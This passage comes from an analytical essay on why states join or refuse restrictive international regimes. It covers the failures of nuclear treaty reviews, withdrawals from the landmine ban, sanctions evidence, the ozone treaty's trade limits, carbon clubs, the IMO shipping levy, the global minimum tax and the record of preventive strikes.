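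Other members had already given up a good deal to keep the negotiations going. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight and lost a passage on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. Although the five nuclear powers were criticising one another in public, they worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals. They had not fully kept their side of the original bargain. Six countries, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, complained afterwards that the states without nuclear weapons had shown most of the flexibility.

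This kind of failure matters less than a failure to ratify, because a member that vetoes the conference document leaves every treaty obligation in force. The treaty still had its 191 parties after a third failure in a row. The danger is that members may gradually stop keeping their promises. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that they could not assume others would keep their promises if they neglected their own. The next review is in 2031.

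### Mines return to Europe's eastern border

The Ottawa treaty bans the use, production, storage and transfer of mines that explode when a person steps on or comes near them. It entered into force in 1999, and no member left for a quarter of a century. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal between 27 June and 20 August 2025. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

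All five border Russia, which had never joined the treaty. They had accepted that imbalance when an invasion seemed unlikely, but changed their minds after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, Finland’s Ministry for Foreign Affairs cites the country's defence needs in a worse security environment and says Finland remains committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims.

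The governments also moved together. Ministers from the three Baltic states and Poland recommended withdrawal in a joint statement in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister did much the same in April. Acting as a group spread the criticism among them, and no country had to leave first on its own.

The Baltic states left the Ottawa Treaty on 27 December 2025, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG, which then expected Finland to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) confirms that Poland's exit, the last of these, took effect on that date. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to make one million from 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's planned stock is more than a quarter of the some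 55 million mines that 94 treaty members have destroyed since they joined.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and it has since made and used mines, dropping some from drones. The other members declared in December that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they imposed no penalty. The rule against wartime exits is meant to hold members to the ban when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a nervous government a reason to leave while it is still at peace, as Ukraine's neighbours did.

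So far, only states bordering Russia have left the mine ban treaty. It had 166 members before five withdrew and has 162 now, because Lebanon joined during a conflict of its own. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* puts the number of states outside the treaty at 35, up from the 31 counted by Landmine Monitor (2025). Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in, so the Russian threat does not fully explain the withdrawals. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 percent more than the year before. The withdrawals did not cause this increase. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty.

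The United States limited its landmines without agreeing to the Mine Ban Treaty. It stayed out because it wanted mines to defend South Korea, but for two decades it made no new ones, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid for more mine clearance than any other country. It relaxed these limits in 2024, when the Biden administration agreed to supply mines to Ukraine. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed most of the remaining limits in a memo. A treaty member would have had to give six months' notice of withdrawal and explain its reasons to the other members.

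### What does high membership prove?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states mostly keep their treaties because most treaties require little of them. If enforcement were unimportant, they reasoned, there should be many cases where states greatly changed their policies under treaties with barely any enforcement. They found few, and noted that where cooperation deepened over time, enforcement usually grew with it.

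Trade is their best case. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, countries could retaliate against a rule-breaker only if every member approved, including the offender, and members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization reversed this rule in 1995, so retaliation now goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts in trade barriers without this change. But this enforcement still depends on consent. From 2017, the United States blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which by the end of 2019 had too few members to hear new cases. A losing country could then stall a ruling by appealing it.

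The weapons treaties partly fit the argument. The nuclear ban treaty has almost no depth for its members. The Chemical Weapons Convention required its eight possessors to destroy their stocks, and it has the most thorough inspections of the five. The Ottawa treaty is the hardest for Downs and colleagues to explain, since members destroyed tens of millions of mines with no inspectors and no penalties. Downs and colleagues could answer that most of those armies no longer valued their mines. That seems right for many countries, but Finland destroyed about a million mines that its army had wanted to keep, because it had promised to. Its later withdrawal suggests that a deep commitment without enforcement can last for years and then end quickly when a member has more to lose by keeping it.

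The same doubt applies to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hardly any of its members have built a bomb, but perhaps the countries that joined were the ones that did not want one. A treaty that had no effect on anyone could still appear to work perfectly. If five of 190 countries wanted nuclear weapons, and those five stayed out and built them while the rest joined, the only countries with nuclear weapons would be the five non-members.

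Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to accept such commitments, then adjusted for that inclination when comparing members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that the treaty had helped to limit their spread. According to CSIS, they think the treaty does this by giving states better information about one another's nuclear activities, which makes cheating riskier, and by affecting domestic politics within member states.

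Their method is a clear improvement on counting bombs inside and outside the treaty, but it leaves two gaps. A government's general attitude to treaties may be a poor guide to whether it wants nuclear weapons. India, for example, joins many agreements but still built the bomb. American pressure also pushed some countries both to sign the treaty and to end their programmes, so part of the treaty's apparent effect may be due to that pressure. A simple comparison could also understate the treaty's effect if some states join in order to hide a programme or obtain technology. Iraq and Libya both joined and then sought the bomb.

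Other researchers have reached mixed results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* refers to 13 quantitative studies of the treaty's effect and examines whether statistics can identify it. Almost every country has joined the treaty, so few comparable ones remain outside it. The West German case is in some ways more informative than the averages, because West Germany was capable of building a bomb, wanted the option, and gave it up. But the treaty and the threat of abandonment worked together in that case, so we can't tell what either would have done alone.

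### What the widely joined treaties have in common

The clearest difference between the treaties with about 190 members and the other two is great-power support. The United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, backed the treaties on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Neither joined the landmine or nuclear ban treaties. Coe and Vaynman describe the superpowers as colluding on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In their account, each helped restrain its own side partly to share the burden and partly so that the other could not gain an advantage by arming its own allies.

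Great powers are more likely to support a treaty that lets them keep what they value most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their nuclear weapons. The United States decided to end its biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, because it saw little military use for such weapons. Low military value also helps to explain how the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines reached 166 members without the United States, Russia or China, and why it lost members that came to need mines again.

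Verification has a less consistent record. The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly as many members as the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the biological treaty has no inspectors and the chemical treaty has many. Leaving out inspections may have made the biological treaty easier to join, both for governments that intended to comply and for the Soviet Union, which violated it. Inspections seem to matter less for how many states sign a treaty than for whether they keep it and whether rivals dare to give up something they value.

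Offering benefits in return can bring in states that would otherwise lose by joining. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology, and the United States added protection for its allies. Five treaties are too few to separate these influences, especially since the great powers were usually the ones able to offer such benefits. The value of a benefit also depends on whether it is delivered. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994, after Russia, the United States and Britain assured it that they would respect its borders. Ukraine did not fully control the warheads, and keeping them would have been expensive and dangerous. But Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, and any government now considering giving up a weapon in return for similar assurances knows that.

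## Can economic penalties bring refusers in?

Governments can press others to accept a restriction by limiting trade with them, taxing their companies or cutting off their aid. Applying these penalties to states that never joined an agreement gives them a reason to join, but applying them to members that break it can discourage states from joining.

### Fines for members, penalties for outsiders

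In the participation game where restraint takes 10 points from a state and gives every state 4, joining a large agreement leaves a state 6 points worse off than staying out. Suppose the agreement also fines members, but not outsiders, 20 points for any violation. A government that intends to comply may still worry that an accident or a disobedient agency will put it in breach. If it thinks the chance is 20 percent, it expects to lose 4 points to fines on average, and joining leaves it 10 points worse off instead of 6.

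The Kyoto Protocol had a penalty of this kind. A country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 percent. Canada was far above its target when it announced in December 2011 that it was leaving, and it never made up any of the shortfall. More than a decade earlier, Barrett had criticised the Kyoto negotiators for working on targets and timetables while giving little thought to participation and enforcement. He thought they should have worked out what kind of agreement they could enforce before bargaining over who would cut how much.

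If the members together impose a penalty of P points on each outsider, a state loses 6 by joining and P by refusing, so it joins when P is at least 6. The same penalty discourages withdrawal, because a state that leaves becomes an outsider.

### A tipping point at 120 members

The penalty usually grows with the number of states that impose it. An embargo that is a nuisance when three countries impose it can ruin an economy when most of the world does. Suppose each member adds 0.05 points to the penalty on every outsider.

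| States already in | Penalty for staying out | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | −5.85 |
| 100 | 5 | −1 |
| 120 | 6 | 0 |
| 150 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 189 | 9.45 | 3.45 |

A state gains by joining only once 120 states are members. Beyond that point, each new member increases the loss from refusing for the rest, and membership climbs to 190. Below it, membership falls. With 100 members, a state still gains a point by leaving, and each departure makes leaving more attractive to the others, until only the three members of the basic game remain. Both outcomes are stable, although the states, the technology and the penalty are the same.

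States can therefore be stuck with a small agreement even if all of them would stay in a large one, because none wants to be among the first 119. A minimum participation clause can solve this problem. If the treaty and its penalties start only when 130 states have ratified, a state that signs early loses nothing in the meantime. Once the treaty starts, a member that left would lose 6.45 points and gain 6. Payments also help, since 2 points of aid for joining would reduce the net cost to 4 and the tipping point to 80 states.

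Real states also differ in size, which matters more than either remedy. If three large markets each added 2 points to the penalty, they alone would induce everyone else to join. A coalition that controls something outsiders need, as a few countries do with advanced AI chips, may not need many members at the start.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea in the laboratory in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), in which players could make the benefits of trade depend on contributing to a public good. Linking the two is risky because a group that fails to cooperate on the public good can lose its trade as well. Linking raised contributions, much as a known threshold had in their earlier experiment.

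### How the ozone treaty got everyone to join

The best evidence for penalties on outsiders is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams all used CFCs. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their consumption by the end of the 1990s, and the members later agreed to a complete phase-out. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had joined, and it did so in January 1989. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

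The treaty restricted trade with states that stayed out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-parties, then stop selling CFCs to them, and then stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The treaty also raised the possibility of restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronic circuit boards. Barrett notes that members never took that step and never needed to. Non-parties were exempt from the restrictions if they could show they were meeting the treaty's limits.

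Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join without money. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, and the members promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, made about a quarter of the world's supply and had long resisted regulation. In 1986 it announced that it would support international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. It was well placed to develop replacements, but these cost more and would not sell widely unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont and environmental campaigners ended up on the same side, as in Yandle's stories of bootleggers and Baptists.

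These influences are hard to separate, but they mattered for different countries. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided over many decades, at a cost of $21 billion. Such estimates are rough, but the benefit would exceed the cost even if it were fifty times smaller. The United States therefore had no incentive to free ride, and no penalty was needed to make it cut CFCs.

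Trade limits mattered more for countries where the industry might have moved. Taiwan is the most informative case. It could not join the treaty because it was not a member of the United Nations, and it could not draw on the fund. It cut its CFC use anyway to protect its export markets. The threat of trade restrictions seems to be the only part of the treaty that can explain this.

The threat was not enough for China and India, which had large home markets and joined only after the fund existed. Barrett is cautious about how much the payments achieved, because he thinks they shifted the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts in poor ones. But he thinks the payments made the penalties fairer. A country that harms the ozone layer but gains little from protecting it is not really a free rider, and threatening it without offering help would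 make it pay for other people's benefit.

The ozone treaty also had an advantage that few others share. According to Barrett, its trade limits were credible mainly because members worried about leakage. Blocking imports from non-parties protected members' own companies, so members wanted to carry out the threat. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would miss its deadline, the other members threatened to restrict its trade, more by implication than openly, and Barrett reports that the threat worked. Russia also received foreign money to close its CFC factories, so the threat may not fully explain the result.

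A government building a secret weapon does not export it, so other countries have no trade in the weapon to block. To penalise the government, they would have to restrict trade in unrelated goods, which hurts their own exporters and consumers.

### Tariffs for a climate club

Economists have studied whether broader trade penalties could do for carbon dioxide what the ozone treaty's penalties did for CFCs. In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) divided the world into 15 regions and modelled whether each would join a club. Members had to impose a minimum carbon price, and they charged a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, each with tariffs from zero to 10 percent.

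With no tariff, the only stable coalitions barely reduced emissions. At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in all or nearly all regions. At $50, high participation required a tariff of about 5 percent. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff fell far short of bringing in every region.

The required tariff rises quickly because the cost of joining does. Suppose that each further tonne of cuts costs steadily more than the last. A carbon price of p then leads a country to cut q = p/s tonnes, where s is how fast the cost rises, and the total cost of those cuts is

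½ × p × q = p²/2s.

Doubling the carbon price doubles the cut in emissions but quadruples the cost, so going from $25 to $100 multiplies the cost by 16. The harm a tariff can do to an outsider is limited by how much that country trades with the members, so a penalty large enough to enforce a modest restriction may be far too small to enforce a deep one. Getting countries to join therefore raises the same problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom found with getting them to comply.

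Nordhaus chose a tariff on all goods because a tariff based on the carbon emitted in making each product would cover too little trade to persuade countries to join. Barrett had earlier thought it virtually impossible to calculate the emissions from making every traded good. The European Union has since begun charging for the emissions from making a few basic materials that it imports, including steel and cement, which suggests that calculating them is feasible, though laborious, for simple products.

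The model also favors the club by assuming that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus wanted governments to change international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid countermeasures, but that change would need the consent of the countries facing the tariffs. Karp and Sakamoto object that Nordhaus's case for trade sanctions starts from one of the simplest models of participation, and they argue that patient countries can form large agreements without sanctions.

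### Who pays for enforcement?

Punishing an outsider is itself a public good, so members are tempted to free ride on that too.

Suppose twenty states are considering sanctions against one refuser, whose restraint would be worth 4 points to each of them. Each state that takes part loses 1 point in trade and raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. If all twenty take part, they lose 20 points in total and gain 80. But each state's own participation gains it only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points, less than the 1 point it loses, so each would rather leave the sanctions to the other nineteen.

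A state that stays out of the sanctions may profit from them. India bought very little Russian oil before 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine and Western governments cut their purchases, Russia sold its oil at a discount, and India became one of its largest customers. The members could penalise states that refuse to join in the sanctions, but someone would have to pay for those penalties too.

One solution is to choose penalties that benefit whoever imposes them, as the ozone treaty did. Small tariffs can also work this way. When a large importer taxes foreign goods, some sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, so foreigners pay part of the tax. Nordhaus's club members therefore have a reason to collect the tariff, but they might also have a reason to keep collecting it after an outsider has agreed to join.

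Alternatively, one powerful state may value the result enough to do most of the enforcing alone. If a single country in the example could get the same result by giving up 3 points of trade, it would do so, because the refuser's restraint is worth 4 points to it. American pressure on countries seeking nuclear weapons looks somewhat like this. But enforcement then lasts only as long as the powerful state wants it to, and hardly applies to that state or its favourites.

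### What sanctions have achieved

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, is the usual starting point for judging sanctions. The 1990 edition covers 115 cases since the First World War. The authors gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the government imposing sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or higher as a success. By this measure, 40 cases, about a third, succeeded.

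The political scientist Robert Pape (1997) rechecked those forty in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* and accepted only five as successes. In 18 cases he thought military force had decided the outcome. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Six were trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge. By his count, sanctions succeeded in about 4 percent of the 115 cases.

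Much of the gap arises because the two sides asked different questions. Hufbauer and colleagues counted sanctions as successful if they helped alongside other pressure. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace war, so he counted a success only when there was no more credible explanation for the target's concession. The looser standard is often more relevant to a restrictive regime, since its members could combine penalties with payments and inspections. But the third edition of the book, with about 200 cases, found that sanctions succeeded about half the time when the goal was a modest policy change and only about 30 percent of the time when the goal was a major one, and giving up a weapon that a government thinks it needs is usually a major change.

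Both counts include only cases in which a government imposed or openly threatened sanctions, so they can miss cases in which the prospect of sanctions deterred a government before any open threat. Barrett makes the general point that a sanction that works well never has to be imposed. Suppose twenty governments are thinking about building a bomb. Fifteen depend on American trade and drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other five trade little with the United States, go ahead, and continue after it imposes sanctions. The record would show no successes in five attempts, although the policy had stopped fifteen of the twenty governments.

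Miller found a similar pattern in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s, American laws began to require cuts in aid to countries that traded in sensitive nuclear technology or tested a bomb, which made the threat of sanctions more believable. In Miller's comparison of countries from 1950 to 2000, those that depended more on the United States were less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme after this change. Sanctions on programmes already under way mostly failed, because the governments still willing to start one had little to lose.

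This is the most encouraging evidence for penalties, but countries that depended on American trade often had American military protection too, which gave them less need for a bomb and something else to lose. The two effects are hard to separate, and Miller counts both as part of a country's vulnerability to American pressure. The finding also suggests that a penalty announced before a programme starts can stop a government that would refuse to give up the programme once it had paid for it. That opportunity has partly passed for a technology that several countries are already developing.

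### When the refuser can hit back

The threats Miller studied came from a superpower and worked on countries that depended on it. In several recent disputes, the refuser was the United States itself or a group of large powers, and could impose penalties of its own.

In 2012 the European Union began requiring all airlines using its airports to hand over emission permits for their flights, including the distance flown outside Europe. Airlines that did not comply faced a fine of €100 per tonne of carbon dioxide and, eventually, a ban from European airports. The European Court of Justice had upheld the law against a challenge by American airlines.

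China told its airlines not to take part and held up orders for Airbus aircraft. Airbus and several European airlines then warned their governments about the cost of a trade conflict. The US Congress passed a law letting the government forbid American airlines to comply. In November 2012, the European Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights into and out of Europe, saying it wanted to help talks at the United Nations' aviation agency.

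The European Union suspended its charge on the flights that mattered most to the refusers. A 2023 law kept the charge largely limited to flights within Europe until the end of 2026, and made any extension to departing flights depend on a review of the aviation agency's scheme. The refusers gave up something too, because governments agreed on that scheme in 2016. But under the scheme airlines buy offsets for emissions above a baseline, with no cap on the emissions themselves, which is much less than Europe had tried to impose.

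### Shipping

The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body that regulates shipping, planned a charge that would apply worldwide from the start. Its Net-Zero Framework would charge ships whose fuel caused greenhouse gas emissions above a limit that tightens over time, and would reward ships that used cleaner fuel. It would raise up to $15 billion a year from 2030, according to *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025). In April 2025, 63 countries voted for the framework and 16 against. That was 80 percent of the votes cast, above the two-thirds needed for formal adoption, which was due in October.

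Staying out would not have protected the United States. Members of the shipping treaty that the framework would amend apply the same rules in their ports to ships from non-parties, so the charge would still have applied to goods shipped between America and most other countries. This strong penalty on outsiders gave the United States a reason to stop the framework from being adopted.

E&E News' *Rubio threatens to retaliate against countries that support shipping carbon tax* quotes an August 2025 warning from Secretary of State Marco Rubio and three other cabinet members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if the measure passed. Schuler reports that before and during the October meeting, the administration threatened supporters, especially developing countries, with tariffs and sanctions. His sources say that the United States and Saudi Arabia also proposed an adoption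 procedure that would have made the rules harder to enforce. On the last day, Saudi Arabia called a vote on a one-year delay that Singapore had proposed. The delay passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions.

The tipping example shows why such threats can work. If all states but one have joined, each member would lose 9.4 points by leaving and save 6, a net loss of 3.4. The remaining state could therefore make leaving the better choice for every member by threatening each with a penalty of more than 3.4 points for staying.

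American pressure seems to have changed how governments voted more than what they wanted, and a vote for delay was not necessarily a vote against the framework. Support for a central charge survived the year of delay. After talks in September 2026, observers cited in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) thought that at least two-thirds of states still favoured it. The threats also do not explain all the opposition. Saudi Arabia and Russia accept in principle the goal of cutting shipping's emissions but object to the economic cost, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*.

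The United States has since softened its position on timing, but it still opposes a carbon tax and a central fund. In November 2026 it told other governments that rules starting in 2029 could be acceptable if they included neither, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026). The countermeasures that Rubio had announced in October 2025 reportedly remained possible.

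The International Maritime Organization (IMO) met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026. It used the day reserved for the adoption vote for more negotiation, which pushed any adoption into 2027, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). By 3 December, governments were preparing to reopen the fuel targets and parts of the pricing system, and the expected start had moved from 2027 to 2029, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026). That outcome still needed approval at the closing session the next day. Any substantial change to the text must then circulate for six months before adoption, the IMO's head said in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026).

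So far the supporters have yielded. The original framework is still formally available, but Schuler thinks it is increasingly unlikely to be adopted unchanged. The United States may not get everything it wants either. If the talks fail, shipping companies expect more regional charges, which would also apply to American trade with those regions.

### The global minimum tax

The 2021 agreement on a minimum tax for large multinational companies dealt with outsiders even more directly. It set a minimum rate of 15 percent. If a company paid less than that somewhere, its home country could collect the difference. If the home country did not, the undertaxed profits rule let other countries where the company operated collect it instead. A government that stayed out would therefore give up revenue to other governments without keeping its companies' taxes low.

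This made refusal a loss, at least on paper. By January 2026, more than 65 countries had begun to apply the agreement, according to CommBank's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). The United States never adopted the rules. When President Trump took office in 2025, he declared in an order that the deal would have "no force or effect" there, according to Albany Advertiser's *Global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026).

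Republicans in Congress then proposed a retaliatory tax, known as section 899, on companies and investors from countries whose taxes the United States considered unfair. In June 2025 the Group of Seven (the United States and six other large economies) agreed to support exempting American multinationals from both the home-country rule and the backstop. Dawn's *G7 agrees to avoid higher taxes for US companies* (2025) describes this as a response to the administration's agreement to drop section 899. In a statement quoted by IBFD, a tax research organisation, the group's leaders called the removal of section 899 "crucial to this overall understanding".

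All 147 members of the wider tax forum accepted the exemption in January 2026. It rests on the argument that the United States has its own minimum taxes. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), it applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. American companies must still pay the top-up taxes that countries charge on profits earned within their own borders. A low-tax country can therefore charge a top-up tax on an American subsidiary there, but if it does not, no other country can.

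The other governments yielded on the part of the agreement meant for refusers. In return, the United States gave up a tax it had not yet imposed. A country with a large enough market can bargain this way, by making a threat and then withdrawing it in exchange for concessions, while giving up little itself.

The result still has some value. Milin and Georges (2026) of the FACT Coalition criticize it in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, but they prefer it to abandoning the minimum tax. A tax agreement that exempts some of the largest companies can still raise money from the others, whereas a ban on a dangerous technology would lose far more of its value by exempting the country most able to build the technology.

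The exemption did not end American opposition to the backstop. An American business group has challenged Belgium's version, arguing among other things that it taxes companies on profits they never received. In September 2026, Belgium's Constitutional Court ruled that the group's case could continue despite the exemption, according to Mondaq's *Belgian Constitutional Court Allows Landmark UTPR Case (Pillar Two) To Continue* (2026). The European Court of Justice can now decide whether the rule is compatible with European and customary international law, and a ruling against it could remove the backstop for companies from every country.

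## What happens when force is used against refusers?

If penalties fail to bring a refuser into a restrictive regime, other governments can threaten to destroy what it is building, which they will not have to do if the threat works. Such an attack is called a preventive strike, meant to stop a state from acquiring a capability it does not yet have.

### When a threat of attack works

A government gives up a programme under threat only if it thinks that its rivals would detect the programme and attack, that the attack would succeed, and that stopping would make it safe.

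Write V for what the finished weapon is worth to the government and H for the harm an attack would do. Let p be the chance of an attack if it continues, a the chance of an attack if it stops, and w the chance that an attack destroys the programme. The government stops if

H(p − a) > V(1 − pw).

The left side is the extra harm it risks by continuing, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose V and H are both 10 points. Rivals have a 90 percent chance of detecting the programme and an 80 percent chance of attacking if they detect it, so p is 0.72. An attack has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, and stopping brings complete safety. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

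| | Extra harm risked by continuing | Expected gain from continuing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7.2 | 4.2 | Stop |
| Chance of detection falls to 50% | 4.0 | 6.8 | Continue |
| Chance of attack after detection falls to 40% | 3.6 | 7.1 | Continue |
| Chance that the attack succeeds falls to 20% | 7.2 | 8.6 | Continue |
| Chance of attack after stopping rises to 40% | 3.2 | 4.2 | Continue |

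With these numbers, a single weakness is enough to make the threat fail. Heavier bombing can make up for some weaknesses by raising H, but it doesn't help if a is as large as p, because a government that thinks it is just as likely to be attacked if it stops has no reason to stop.

An attacker can fail to find nuclear sites even after years of attention. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, it missed some because it did not know they existed or where they were, as Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The chance of success also falls as the number of targets rises. Fuhrmann lists six sites in Iran that an attacker would probably have needed to hit. If each raid had a 90 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all six would be 53 percent. Surviving scientists can also rebuild what was destroyed.

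A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would badly harm the attacker, and a refuser with nuclear weapons can do far more harm. Suppose a refuser has 20 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy each with 95 percent probability. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the attacker would probably face at least one surviving bomb. Governments have still considered such attacks, and at least one has tried. Fuhrmann reports that the Soviet Union seriously contemplated striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test. In 1991, Iraq fired missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, and missed.

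The hardest part may be convincing refusers that they will be safe if they comply. Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its nuclear programme, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. NATO intervened over his treatment of the rebellion, not over weapons, but North Korean officials cited Libya as proof that disarming is dangerous.

### What the law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. It allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and it lets the Security Council authorise force against a threat to peace. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but few would extend this to a weapon years from completion. A ban does not bind a state that declines to sign it, and declining to sign is not an armed attack.

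The Security Council can authorise force only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France vetoes it. The Council therefore cannot authorise force against any of those five, or against a state that one of them protects. If the restricted technology were frontier AI, the two leading developers, the United States and China, would both have a veto.

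International law has done more to make preventive strikes politically damaging than to punish them. In 1981 the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor but imposed no sanctions.

### Which states get attacked

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if the two had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies diverged. The estimate for past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, which makes a chance result unlikely. Other researchers later got the same figures from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not independently test the theory.

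Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation deterred attackers, but some individual cases suggest that it did. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute, and Fuhrmann says that fear of condemnation was one reason India never attacked. The United States held back from bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because of the military consequences. The finding and these cases are compatible if a threatened government draws up plans regardless of the consequences and weighs them only when it has to decide whether to attack.

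Every non-nuclear state in Fuhrmann's record of strikes was undemocratic, although several democracies also considered or built the bomb. Governments have used force against enemies they feared, whether or not those enemies had broken a rule. A regime that relied on such attacks would probably enforce its ban against some refusers and tolerate others.

### Iraq, Syria and North Korea

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel said the reactor served a secret weapons programme, although it was under international inspection.

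In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer draws on new Iraqi sources to conclude that the attack on the Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, while forcing Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was badly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, she also found that Iraq's earlier nuclear work lacked direction and that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons.

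Saddam Hussein was already at war with Iran and might eventually have sought a bomb anyway, so the strike may not be solely to blame for his pursuit of one. But it clearly did not end Iraq's nuclear ambitions; the 1991 war and the inspections that followed did. The attack made Iraq keener to have a bomb but less able to build one, and a government judging the raid by the destroyed reactor would have noticed only the reduced ability. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

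Syria is better evidence for using force. In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor at al Kibar, built with North Korean help, before it began running. Few governments objected to the raid, and Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Israel's prime minister had asked President George W. Bush to carry out the raid, but Bush declined, thinking it would be militarily simple but politically damaging. Syria seems never to have rebuilt the reactor. Syria had depended on one plant and a foreign supplier, and civil war broke out there four years after the raid.

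Syria is also evidence that one strike does not deter imitators. Its government knew about the strike on Osirak and still built a reactor in secret.

North Korea shows the risk of not using force. In 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry and other American officials were, in his words, "prepared to risk a war to stop" its nuclear program. They settled instead for the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel and the promise of power reactors. The deal lasted about eight years, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. An attack in 1994 might have prevented that test, but it might also have started a war in which North Korean artillery shelled Seoul. Because nobody can know what an attack would have led to, both sides of the argument over using force still cite the case. Attacking North Korea has since become far more dangerous.

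### Iran from June 2025

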